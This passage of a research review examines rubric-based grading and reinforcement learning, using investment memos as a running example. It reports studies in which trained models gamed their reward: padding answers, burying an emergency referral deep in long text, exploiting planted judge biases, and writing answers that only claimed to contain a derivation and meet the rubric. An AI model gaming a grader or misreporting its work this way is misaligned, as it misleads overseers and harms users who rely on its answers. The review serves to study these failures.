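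When a criterion specifies an expected value, the chance that a brief mention of a risk gets credit ($q$ in the earlier formula) is close to zero. For example, "Customer concentration is a risk" would fail a criterion that requires the value of the toolmaker without its largest customer.

Lee and colleagues also give evidence that a rubric needs more than the right topics to score answers well. They compared rubrics from several automatic methods with experts' rubrics on three finance benchmarks. When only the topic had to match, one method, Qworld, covered more of the experts' criteria than Lee and colleagues' own method. Yet Qworld's rubrics agreed least with the experts' on how to rank answers, out of six methods tested, on all three benchmarks. On BigFinanceBench the agreement was 0.42 for Qworld and 0.62 for Lee and colleagues' method, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.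 When the expected value had to match as well, Qworld covered 24% of the experts' criteria and Lee and colleagues' method covered 61%. They say that matching by topic alone "rewards enumeration". The finding concerns lists in rubrics rather than in memos, but a rubric that names topics without values also gives a grader no way to tell a correct memo from a plausible wrong one.

The result was less clear on FrontierFinance, another of the benchmarks. A method called EvalAgent covered more topics there than Lee and colleagues' method and agreed with the experts about as well. Lee and colleagues link this to the experts' rubrics, which list many facts not requested in the questions. One rubric has 339 criteria, while the median is 21. Rubrics can therefore turn into long lists even when experts write them.

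Three of the developer's analysts compared 45 pairs of rubrics, each with one expert rubric and one automatic rubric, without knowing which was which. They preferred the automatic rubric in 107 of 135 judgements, and one analyst commented that the better rubrics stayed close to the question. Analysts from outside the company would need to repeat the test before readers could rely much on the result.

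Expected values work best for questions with a correct answer, but nobody can look up whether the toolmaker's customer will renew. For questions of judgement, Lee and colleagues accept any well-supported conclusion and give 6/13 of the points to the thesis and the rest to evidence and reasoning. These criteria seem easier to meet. GPT-6 Astra got 87% of the points for judgement, compared with 70% for quantities and 69% for other facts, although the three figures cover different sets of questions. In all these cases, a memo with a correct answer keeps its full score even if it adds 20 true but useless risks.

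### Use in training

Researchers built most of these rubrics to compare finished models, and Lee and colleagues state that they did not study theirs as training rewards. A rubric that ranks finished models reasonably well may still have gaps that a model would learn to exploit over thousands of training updates. Two of the papers do report training experiments.

Lau and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 3 4B and 32B, on 80 of their tasks with the rubric score as the only reward. They used Dr. GRPO and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse attempts. On 20 other tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 0.01 to as much as 0.13, and the larger model's from 0.03 to as much as 0.14. The researchers inspected the trained models' work and found that the models used tools more often, but saw no evidence of reward hacking.

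That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was a weak test for padding. More than half of the collected attempts had scored zero, often because the model had failed to produce a usable file. At that level, finishing the spreadsheet raises the score more than padding it does. The models also learned from a fixed pool of 16 attempts per task, made before training began, so they had little chance to discover new ways of raising the score and build on them. And because the rubrics include many checks on figures and formulas, they reward lists less than a memo rubric might.

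Xiao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 27 billion parameters on 172 machine-generated research tasks that were separate from the FinanceGym benchmark. The rubric supplied 60% of the reward, and a judge's assessment of the report's coherence, grounding in sources and research process supplied the other 40%. The model's FinanceGym score rose from 32.4% to 32.8%, a gain smaller than the first score's standard error of 0.8 points. This change is too small to show whether training on finance rubrics leads to longer lists of risks.

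## What models learn when rubric scores are the reward

The finance experiments described so far are too small, or too different from memo writing, to show what a model learns from a coverage rubric, which mostly gives points for mentioning listed items. Better evidence comes from two studies that trained models on rubrics in medicine and other fields, then checked the answers by standards other than the training score. In medicine, both found signs of reward hacking, with the score rising while the quality it was meant to measure fell.

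### Higher scores, worse medical answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each training twice, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. The medical run with the strong judge is the most informative, because the judge's mistakes can explain only a small part of the results.

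The researchers compared answers from the trained and untrained models on 500 medical prompts. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. The same three models then gave a rubric-free judgement, an overall comparison made without seeing the rubric, and preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on six qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
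|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but everything else fell, including conciseness, which dropped by 2.91. The pattern in science was the same but milder. With the strong judge, overall quality fell by 0.31 points, and the trained model won 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons. The weak judge led to larger declines, of 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science.

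The instructions for the rubric-free comparison probably widened the gap. They told the judging models to look for padding and to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. An investor might well give the same instructions, but a model asked only which answer was more helpful might have preferred the untrained model's answers less often.

### What the trained model added

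Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check, to find out where the extra points came from. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which check correctness or penalise something undesirable, accounted for 8.6%.

A criterion that checks whether something is present in an answer can still require substance. Almost half of the rubric weight was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and only 3.3% was for mentioning a topic. The answers became padded even though the rubrics mostly required more than mentioning a topic.

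| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a suitable style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
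| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which account for about 22% of the total gain in score but only 8.4% of the weight. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so training on hidden rubrics can teach a model to include it habitually.

The model also learned some real content. About 46% of the gain came from points for specific statements, which a model can't earn with one stock sentence. Its answers contained more of what the rubric writers wanted, as well as more padding.

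During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers compared answers to each prompt across eight stages. As answers to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting absence-based criteria had no relationship with length.

However, the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to meeting presence-based criteria. The answers may have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. If one claim in ten is false, a memo with 10 claims has one error on average, and a memo with 28 has almost three. The rubric-free judges scored factual correctness partly by counting errors, so their lower rating doesn't prove the model became less accurate per claim, though an investor would still have more false statements to find.

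Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this analysis is correlational. Presence-based scores, length and false claims rose together, but the researchers did not train a second model on a rubric with more absence-based criteria to see whether its answers stayed short. They also trained only one model in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The trained model's answers became 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times before, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers suggest that these weaker effects are consistent with the greater weight HealthBench rubrics put on absence-based criteria (22.5%). But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't have changed how it wrote. The smaller growth in length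 explains the smaller loss of quality more directly.

### How important advice gets buried

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured whether a medical answer gets the main decision right. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 300 steps with the usual weighted sum as the reward, repeating each run three times from different random starting points. They then scored answers to HealthBench questions on coverage, which uses the criteria written for each question, and on appropriateness, which uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. One appropriateness criterion is whether an emergency referral is clear or lost in a long text.

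The smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test.

The smaller model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one case that called for an ambulance, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, which were to make a referral that was urgent enough without being alarmist or wordy, and to either ask for missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation.

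Memo B has much the same fault. It lists the big contract as risk number 14, where a reader could easily miss it or fail to see that it matters more than the other risks.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the physicians' criteria. On answers that physicians had also graded, it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). All three judges scored the answers as less appropriate after training, but the size of the decline depended heavily on the judge. Scores from GPT-5.6-luna fell from 33.7 to 14.4, while those from a judge in the same family as the training judge fell from 78.0 to 69.8.

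The untrained model's medical answers were also flawed. The researchers say it scored well on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that missed most of the criteria for each question. The equivalent investment memo would be a short note with a clear recommendation and too little evidence. In those terms, training added some of the missing evidence but made the recommendation harder to find.

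### Why writing improved

In the same study, the researchers trained separate models on science questions, general dialogue and writing tasks. To compare the fields, they used four general criteria. An answer should deal with the main request first, suit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. They also had two judges compare the answers without a rubric.

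| Field | Untrained model's score | Change after training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

(The percentages leave out ties and cases where a judge changed its mind when the order of the answers was reversed.)

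Medicine probably declined most because its rubric let a model gain points both by naming something without analysing it and by adding correct material that nobody had asked for. The researchers ran their editing test on answers written without rubric training in all four fields. In medicine, naming an item earned 32% as much as adding unrequested material. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and naming an item earned nothing detectable in science or writing.

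The science criteria often required a derivation, so a name alone was not enough. The science model had to write real explanations to earn more points, and it wrote too many. The share of its answers without unhelpful or repeated material fell by about 35 percentage points, while the share that dealt with the main request first hardly changed.

The judges disagreed completely about whether this made the science answers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, even though almost all of the trained answers it preferred failed the test for unhelpful or repeated material. It seems to have given more weight to completeness than to length, whereas GPT-5.6-luna did not. An analyst researching a new company and a portfolio manager deciding whether to buy could disagree about a long memo in the same way.

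In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model more often than not. Its scores on the four criteria fell mostly because of unhelpful or repeated material, so the drop is weaker evidence of harm than the medical result.

The improvement in writing is harder to explain. The writing rubrics gave almost as many extra points for unrequested substance as the medical ones did, so by the same reasoning writing should have declined. The researchers suggest that the writing model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but they leave the question open. The difference may also be that extra detail often improves a story or an essay, while a worried parent needs one piece of advice quickly. The untrained model also had its lowest score in writing, which left more room for improvement.

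The number of criteria alone doesn't explain the different results across fields. Science had an average of 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other three fields had 27 to 32 positive ones. Writing improved with much the same kind of rubric that accompanied the collapse in medicine. With only four fields, the researchers could not separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the task.

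An investment memo is a piece of writing, but as in a medical consultation, the reader has a decision to make and may act on the wrong point. If that similarity matters most, the medical result is the better guide, though an experiment on memos would have to confirm it.

### Missing criteria or the way of adding them up

The two studies explain the decline in medicine differently. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics leave out, since it is easy to list facts that an answer should contain but hard to list every way it could be bloated, misleading or irrelevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to additive aggregation, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier points.

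The second study tested both ideas on the smaller model and found that the way the criteria were combined affected appropriateness, which had fallen by 28.1 points under the weighted sum. Appropriateness ended up 10.7 points higher than under the weighted sum when the judge read the same criteria and gave a single overall score. It was 8.9 points higher when the model got credit only for complete groups of criteria, with their wording unchanged.

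But so does a missing criterion. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, which asked whether the answer dealt with the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. They gave it between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Appropriateness ended up 8.2 points higher, almost as much as with the grouped criteria. (The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some of this gain may come from training on something near the test.)

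Using the overall score and the extra criterion together raised appropriateness by 18.1 points, close to the 18.9-point sum of their separate effects. This suggests that the two explanations describe different problems, and that solving one does little to solve the other. Even with both changes, appropriateness was 44.1, 10 points below the untrained model's score.

In science, the evidence that aggregation caused the loss is weaker. Changing how the judge combined the criteria, without rewriting them, recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. The researchers recovered 7.5 points when they also rewrote the criteria as a few broader requirements.

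The training examples do not seem to be the cause. The researchers trained another copy of the model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate answers from the collection that supplied the medical rubrics. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, even though each example was the highest-scoring of six answers on the rubric. Imitating high-scoring answers therefore had a very different effect from raising the score over hundreds of updates.

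For the toolmaker memo, the two explanations call for different changes. If the rubric is incomplete, its writer should add a criterion that rewards leaving out risks that would not affect the decision. If the problem is adding up the points, a memo that doesn't estimate how much losing the contract would cost should not make up the lost points by naming exchange rates and staff turnover. The medical results support both changes.

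### Training can also make answers shorter

Answers can get shorter during training on a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run with a small Qwen3 model on 402 prompts that test whether a model can follow complex instructions. Each prompt had about seven criteria written or checked by experts. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer shrank by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens (words or parts of words).

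The difference probably comes from what the criteria reward. A model usually follows an instruction by doing what the user specified, so extra material earns no reward and may break another instruction. The experiment was small, and the researchers chose the best stage of training using the same 81 prompts, which may overstate the improvement in score. It still shows that not every rubric lengthens a model's answers.

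Rubric length may matter too. Mei, Gu and colleagues (*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics of different lengths. With 40 to 50 criteria per prompt, the model averaged 50.6 on research tasks that required searching and 69.0 on expert reasoning questions. With 5 to 8 criteria, it averaged 48.7 and 72.8. Longer rubrics therefore seem to work better for search tasks and shorter ones for reasoning. But rubrics with 15 to 25 criteria gave lower scores than the shortest ones on both kinds of task, so scores did not change steadily with length.

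In another reported case, two trained models sent the same search queries but wrote different answers. The model trained on criteria averaging about five words picked out separate facts, such as drug names and cut-offs for a lung test, and scored 0.875. The other, trained on criteria averaging 27 words, wrote a narrative that missed some of those facts and scored 0.500. This is only one case, but a memo writer trained on dozens of brief criteria might likewise learn to collect facts instead of connecting them.

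### The nearest evidence from finance

The training run by Xiao and colleagues is the closest match to investment memos because their model writes financial research reports. Training added only 0.4 points to the total score. The score for facts available at the time rose from 45.7% to 46.2%, and the score for anticipating later events rose from 11.8% to 12.1%. Giving the untrained model better financial tools and working procedures had added 7.1 points. A model's style can change even when its score barely moves, but the main results do not include the length of the reports or the number of risks in them.

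*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), from the accounting software company Intuit, reports a more encouraging result. Intuit trained a model to advise businesses, with a reward based on several yes-or-no measures of advice quality and a check for harmful advice. The researchers also estimated from observational data, without relying on the judge, how much the advice would raise gross profit. By that estimate, the trained model did about twice as well as the best commercial model tested.

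The untrained model came last on the rubric but second on estimated profit, so rubric scores did not reliably show which of the existing models gave the most valuable advice. Training on the rubric still raised estimated profit, which is evidence that rubric training does not always harm usefulness in finance. However, a rubric that names eight risks may encourage more listing than one that scores the quality of a single piece of advice.

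*Trading-R1* (2025) instead rewards investment analyses for having five to seven sections, with four to seven bullet points in each, and for how well each point combines an opinion with evidence. A later part of the reward depends on whether the trading decision suited the stock's subsequent return. The target range removes the incentive to keep adding points indefinitely. But an analysis with six sections would still need 24 to 42 points to meet the target, regardless of how many of them matter to the decision.

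### An inventory of firms and a synthesis

A case in *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference between a list and an argument easier to see. The task was to write a report on the AI investments of major consulting firms, including their products, clients, strategy, training programmes and future trends. This is a business task, though it doesn't call for a recommendation to buy or sell.

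DR Tulu-8B picked a set of firms and gathered facts about each, scoring 32.6 out of 100. The model trained by Zhu and colleagues scored 47.6. It started with a pattern across the industry and ended by grouping the firms into roles, such as builders of AI platforms and specialists in strategy and governance.

The inventory scored especially badly on comprehensiveness (24.7 against 47.1), while the readability scores were almost equal (37.2 and 38.5). A list can therefore look thorough and still cover a question poorly. But DR Tulu also failed to find several important items, according to its own report, so missing information may explain its low score as much as structure does.

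Both models had trained on rubrics, so the case can't show that rubric training causes inventories. The rubrics did differ, with about 42% of Zhu and colleagues' criteria concerning reasoning, comparison or report structure and the rest concerning facts. But they also told their model in the system prompt to synthesise rather than enumerate, which could explain the difference in the models' outputs even if the reward had no effect. They chose this example to illustrate their method. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs of reports, human evaluators preferred their model 12 times and DR Tulu 8 times, with 10 ties, a much narrower lead than the case suggests.

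### What would have to hold for memos

A search found no experiment that trained a model on a coverage rubric in finance and then counted the risks in its memos or measured the memos' length. Whether the medical results apply to memos therefore depends on the conditions described earlier: a rubric that rewards mentions, a judge that accepts brief ones, and little penalty for length. A memo rubric made by listing every risk and catalyst in a set of reference reports could easily give criteria that check only for mentions as much weight as they had in the medical rubrics.

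*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reduced the reward for length only when an answer passed 4,096 tokens. The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, or about 2,900 tokens at a typical four characters per token, so most of the added length went unpenalized. A model writing memos under a low word limit would have to choose what to include, though it could still choose badly.

The model's ability also matters, and these experiments used small models. The strongest models of late 2026 can do far more of the analysis, so with the same rubric they might estimate the contract loss correctly and still pad the memo.

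## Why judges give credit for padding

Memo B earned 24 of its 36 points by naming eight risks in one sentence each. A judge may award such points because it misreads the memo and gives credit for analysis that isn't there, which a better judge would avoid. It may also read the memo correctly and apply a criterion that requires only a mention, in which case a better judge would award the same points.

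### Credit for things the text does not contain

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit for a criterion but all three models on their panel did not. One language model explained each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller one sorted the explanations into types. The examples in the table are invented for the toolmaker.

| The judge's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Text that wrongly gets credit |
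|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Names the big contract and estimates the cost of losing it | "The company depends on one large customer." |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | Recommends a small position until the customer renews | "Investors should keep the renewal date in mind." |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | States that a stronger dollar would reduce export sales | "Exchange rates could affect results." |

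Most mistakes of the first type, and 32.9% of all cases, involved a two-part criterion where the answer met only one part. Accepting too few items from a list accounted for only about 3%, although criteria that ask for several items carried 17.9% of the rubric weight in medicine. Judges may therefore be fairly reliable at scoring the length of a list of risks but less reliable at checking whether each risk comes with the required analysis.

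The panel's members are language models too, so their refusals don't prove a mistake. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts, they scored between 79 and 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, which is about how well human graders agree with one another on similar tasks. Counting only unanimous refusals also leaves out cases where the panel was split.

### Wrong credits during training

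To see how the mistakes developed, the researchers compared answers every 25 training steps. For criteria that the judge had refused at one check and credited at the next, they measured how much of the new credit the whole panel rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. (Some of this may be chance, because a judge that wavers on a criterion will sometimes credit it at one check after refusing it at the last.)

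A likely reason for the rise in wrong credit is that the policy first picks up the points it can earn legitimately, so more of its later gains have to come from the judge's mistakes. In medicine, the panel's score for the model trained with the weak judge levelled off at about 0.38 out of 1 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. For more capable models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, wrong credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

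Weak judges also tend to err by giving too much credit. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of the science criteria and wrongly denied credit for 4.4%. Another candidate judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% of the medical criteria and wrongly denied credit for 1.0%. With a judge like this, each extra sentence is another chance to earn a point by mistake. This may be one reason medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one.

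The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of grading against a rubric, not flaws of one model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that training moved the model towards answers that a lenient judge passes but a stricter one fails. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the untrained model's answer while the stricter DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training, this happened on about 45% of the criteria.

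### Answers that only claim to meet the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of treating implied content as stated. They trained models on science questions in two ways. One model first imitated finished answers by a larger model that could see the rubric. The other wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions, which were also made with the rubric in view. Both then went through reinforcement learning with the rubric score as the reward.

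After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One question asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The first model's answer stated that it contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it a perfect score of 1.000 and gave 0.648 to the second model's answer, which contained actual equations.

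The researchers then had the same judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged answers with an instruction not to give credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge could evidently distinguish a claim from a derivation, but its original instructions hadn't made it do so.

A memo could use the same trick by claiming that it "quantifies every material risk and links each one to the valuation". For their final comparisons, the researchers also required a judge to quote the passage that earned the credit. That would expose an empty claim, but memo B's list of risks would keep all its points because the judge could quote each risk.

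### Planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known ones. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric as usual. The other looks for a single irrelevant feature, and the reward becomes

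$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions from HealthBench, which made eight runs.

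In six runs the model learned to exploit the bias, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. The model did not learn to exploit blessings in instruction following or the format in medicine. The researchers suspect that both features were so rare in those settings that the model would have needed much more training to find them.

Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the difference, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 when a feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones.

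| Bias planted in instruction following | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The medical runs followed the same order, with odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 and starts at steps 68, 91 and 460. Six runs are not many, but the pattern has a plausible mechanism. When a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, so the policy uses it more and receives the bonus more often.

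None of the planted biases favoured lists or length. If the pattern extends to memos, though, a judge's bias toward named risks would be among the first that a policy learns to exploit, because good memos also name risks. Self-praise is rarer in good memos, so a policy would probably take longer to learn to exploit a bias toward it.

Exploiting the planted bias also made the model worse in some runs. Its HealthBench score started at 42.8, rose to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

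### Credit for what the criterion asks

The second cause doesn't depend on the judge making a mistake. The best evidence for it is the editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The full medical results below are from answers to 300 cases and are given in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
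| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer changes its score by about a point through noise alone, so changes of that size mean little. Naming an item raises the score by much more, but deleting the key recommendation changes it by only about as much as rewording does. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, gain one medical term and score more than six points higher.

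If the judge had been matching loosely, naming the general topic should have raised the reward. If it had been accepting half-met requirements, partly meeting a criterion should have earned more than 2.2 points. Neither edit gained much, so most of the 7.3 points probably came from criteria that a bare name does satisfy. But no physician checked the individual credits, so some may have been mistakes.

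For the toolmaker, "a new tariff on imported steel" would correspond to naming an item and "trade policy" to naming the topic. A model trained on such a reward would learn to name specific risks without analysing them. This padding is more convincing than vague warnings, because a list of named tariffs, competitors and regulations looks researched.

Whether the result carries over to investment memos depends on the criteria. In medicine, naming an item left the reward unchanged in only 37 of the 300 cases. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, it left the reward unchanged in 195. Results should be closer to those in science if a memo rubric requires an estimate of the toolmaker's value without its biggest customer, and closer to those in medicine if the criterion is whether the memo "identifies customer concentration".

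The grading instructions can make a criterion even easier to meet. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to require every part of a criterion, unless it introduces examples with "such as", "for example" or "including", in which case one example is enough. A judge following that rule would decide that a memo meets the criterion "Discusses the main risks, such as customer concentration, tariffs and competition" even if it mentions only tariffs and omits customer concentration.

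A human expert would have to give the same credit. Under the grading guide in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers write 1 if an AI answer explicitly mentions a legal issue, and record separately whether it predicts the right conclusion on that issue. Separate marks help show where a model fails. But if a developer adds them together in a reward, an answer can get half the marks by raising every issue without resolving any.

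One cause can also turn into the other. If a judge keeps giving credit when a memo meets only half of a compound criterion, an obvious fix is to split the criterion into two atomic ones. The judge then stops making that mistake and its measured agreement with experts rises, but a bare mention of the contract still earns points because the rubric now awards them for it.

### How well judges agree with finance experts

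Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. A simple percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two graders who each pass 90% of criteria at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match and $p_e$ the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The difference can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with people's preferences between chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa matched people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. (Part of this gap may come from ties, which the percentage leaves out.)

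Three of the finance benchmarks report how well their judges agree with experts:

| Benchmark | What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Single criteria, on 101 finance and legal tasks | Kappa of 0.60 for the two best judges, 0.54 for a third and 0.59 between two experts |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report | 98.67% where both panels were unanimous, 90.42% overall |
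| *Deep FinResearch Bench* | The quality of whole reports on eight companies | 80.0%, 53.8% and 31.2% for three judges |

Akyürek and colleagues found that o4 Mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. That is a good result for the judges, but the standard isn't very high. If two graders each pass half of the criteria, a kappa of 0.60 means they disagree on one criterion in five, or about three in a typical finance rubric of 16.

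Luan and colleagues compared three judges with three financial analysts who each had about ten years' experience. The 98.67% figure covers only the 2,867 items on which the three judges were unanimous and the three analysts were too. The other 1,185 items were presumably harder. Across all the items, the judges' majority verdict matched the analysts' 90.42% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. Individual judges also agreed with individual analysts slightly more often than the analysts agreed with one another (84.8% against 81.1%).

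When Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times, its verdict changed on 10.0% of the criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. The difference is modest, but it means that scores for the analysis investors need are noisier than scores for following instructions.

Haque and colleagues had eight experts and three AI judges rate reports from poor to excellent on comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and analytical depth. They then measured how often each judge's grading of a pair of reports matched the experts'. GPT-5 matched 80.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 31.2%. The test covered only four reports on each company, and newer models may do better, but it shows that three models among the strongest of their time could differ greatly as judges of a report's quality.

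### From single criteria to a whole memo

A judge can agree closely with an expert on each criterion and still produce a misleading overall score. If an expert graded the two toolmaker memos with the rubric described earlier, memo A would still get 33 points and memo B 36. The expert and the judge would agree on every criterion, with a kappa of 1, but the expert might still throw memo B away. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of rubrics for legal work, points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. The rubric for the toolmaker memos had no criterion for recording that the contract came 14th.

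Repeatable verdicts don't solve this either. Luan and colleagues call the criteria that pass their filters "gold", but they state that the label refers to how reproducible and informative a criterion is and doesn't prove it correct. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gave almost the same verdicts every time but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. With Qwen 3 8B, one of the two positions won about 69% of the time instead of 50%.

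Agreement figures also come from ordinary answers, while training searches for unusual ones. Suppose each memo fails ten criteria and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly crediting each one. About 9% of memos will get two or more undeserved credits. A group of 16 memos has a 76% chance of containing at least one of these, and GRPO will tend to reinforce whatever else that memo contains. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, but when mistakes always favour the same kind of text, the policy learns to write more of it.

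A small difference in how well judges agree with experts can matter a great deal. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge scored 76.3 for agreement with medical experts' verdicts, and their strong judge scored 80.2. A developer who saw only those scores might well have chosen the weak judge because it is far cheaper. After training, though, the weak judge had given about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one.

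### The same bank documents under different judges

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) shows how much a document's score can depend on the judge. It reviews the development of a system that writes presentations for corporate and investment bankers. Over eight rounds, judges graded 17 presentations, such as credit reviews and acquisition pitches, and coding agents changed the system mainly to fix the defects the judges had quoted.

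The rubric gives unusual weight to focus, with 15 of its 100 points for a summary that a reader can take in within ten seconds and 15 for the recommendation. Even so, Claude Sonnet gave the 17 presentations from round 7 an average score of 75.5, while Qwen3.8-27B gave the same presentations 93.4. Three lenient judges would have sent nine or ten of them to clients without corrections, while three strict ones would have sent none. Across eight judges, differences between judges accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and differences between presentations for only 14%. The rest came from noise and from judges' different reactions to particular presentations.

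Scores also varied between gradings of the same presentations. From two pairs of gradings by Claude Opus, Gibert and colleagues estimate that one presentation's score has to change by about 8 points before a developer can rule out noise. At one stage, Sonnet scored the presentations 11.8 points higher than Opus did. When Sonnet graded the same files again five days later, its average was 1.2 points below that of Opus. The researchers couldn't identify the cause.

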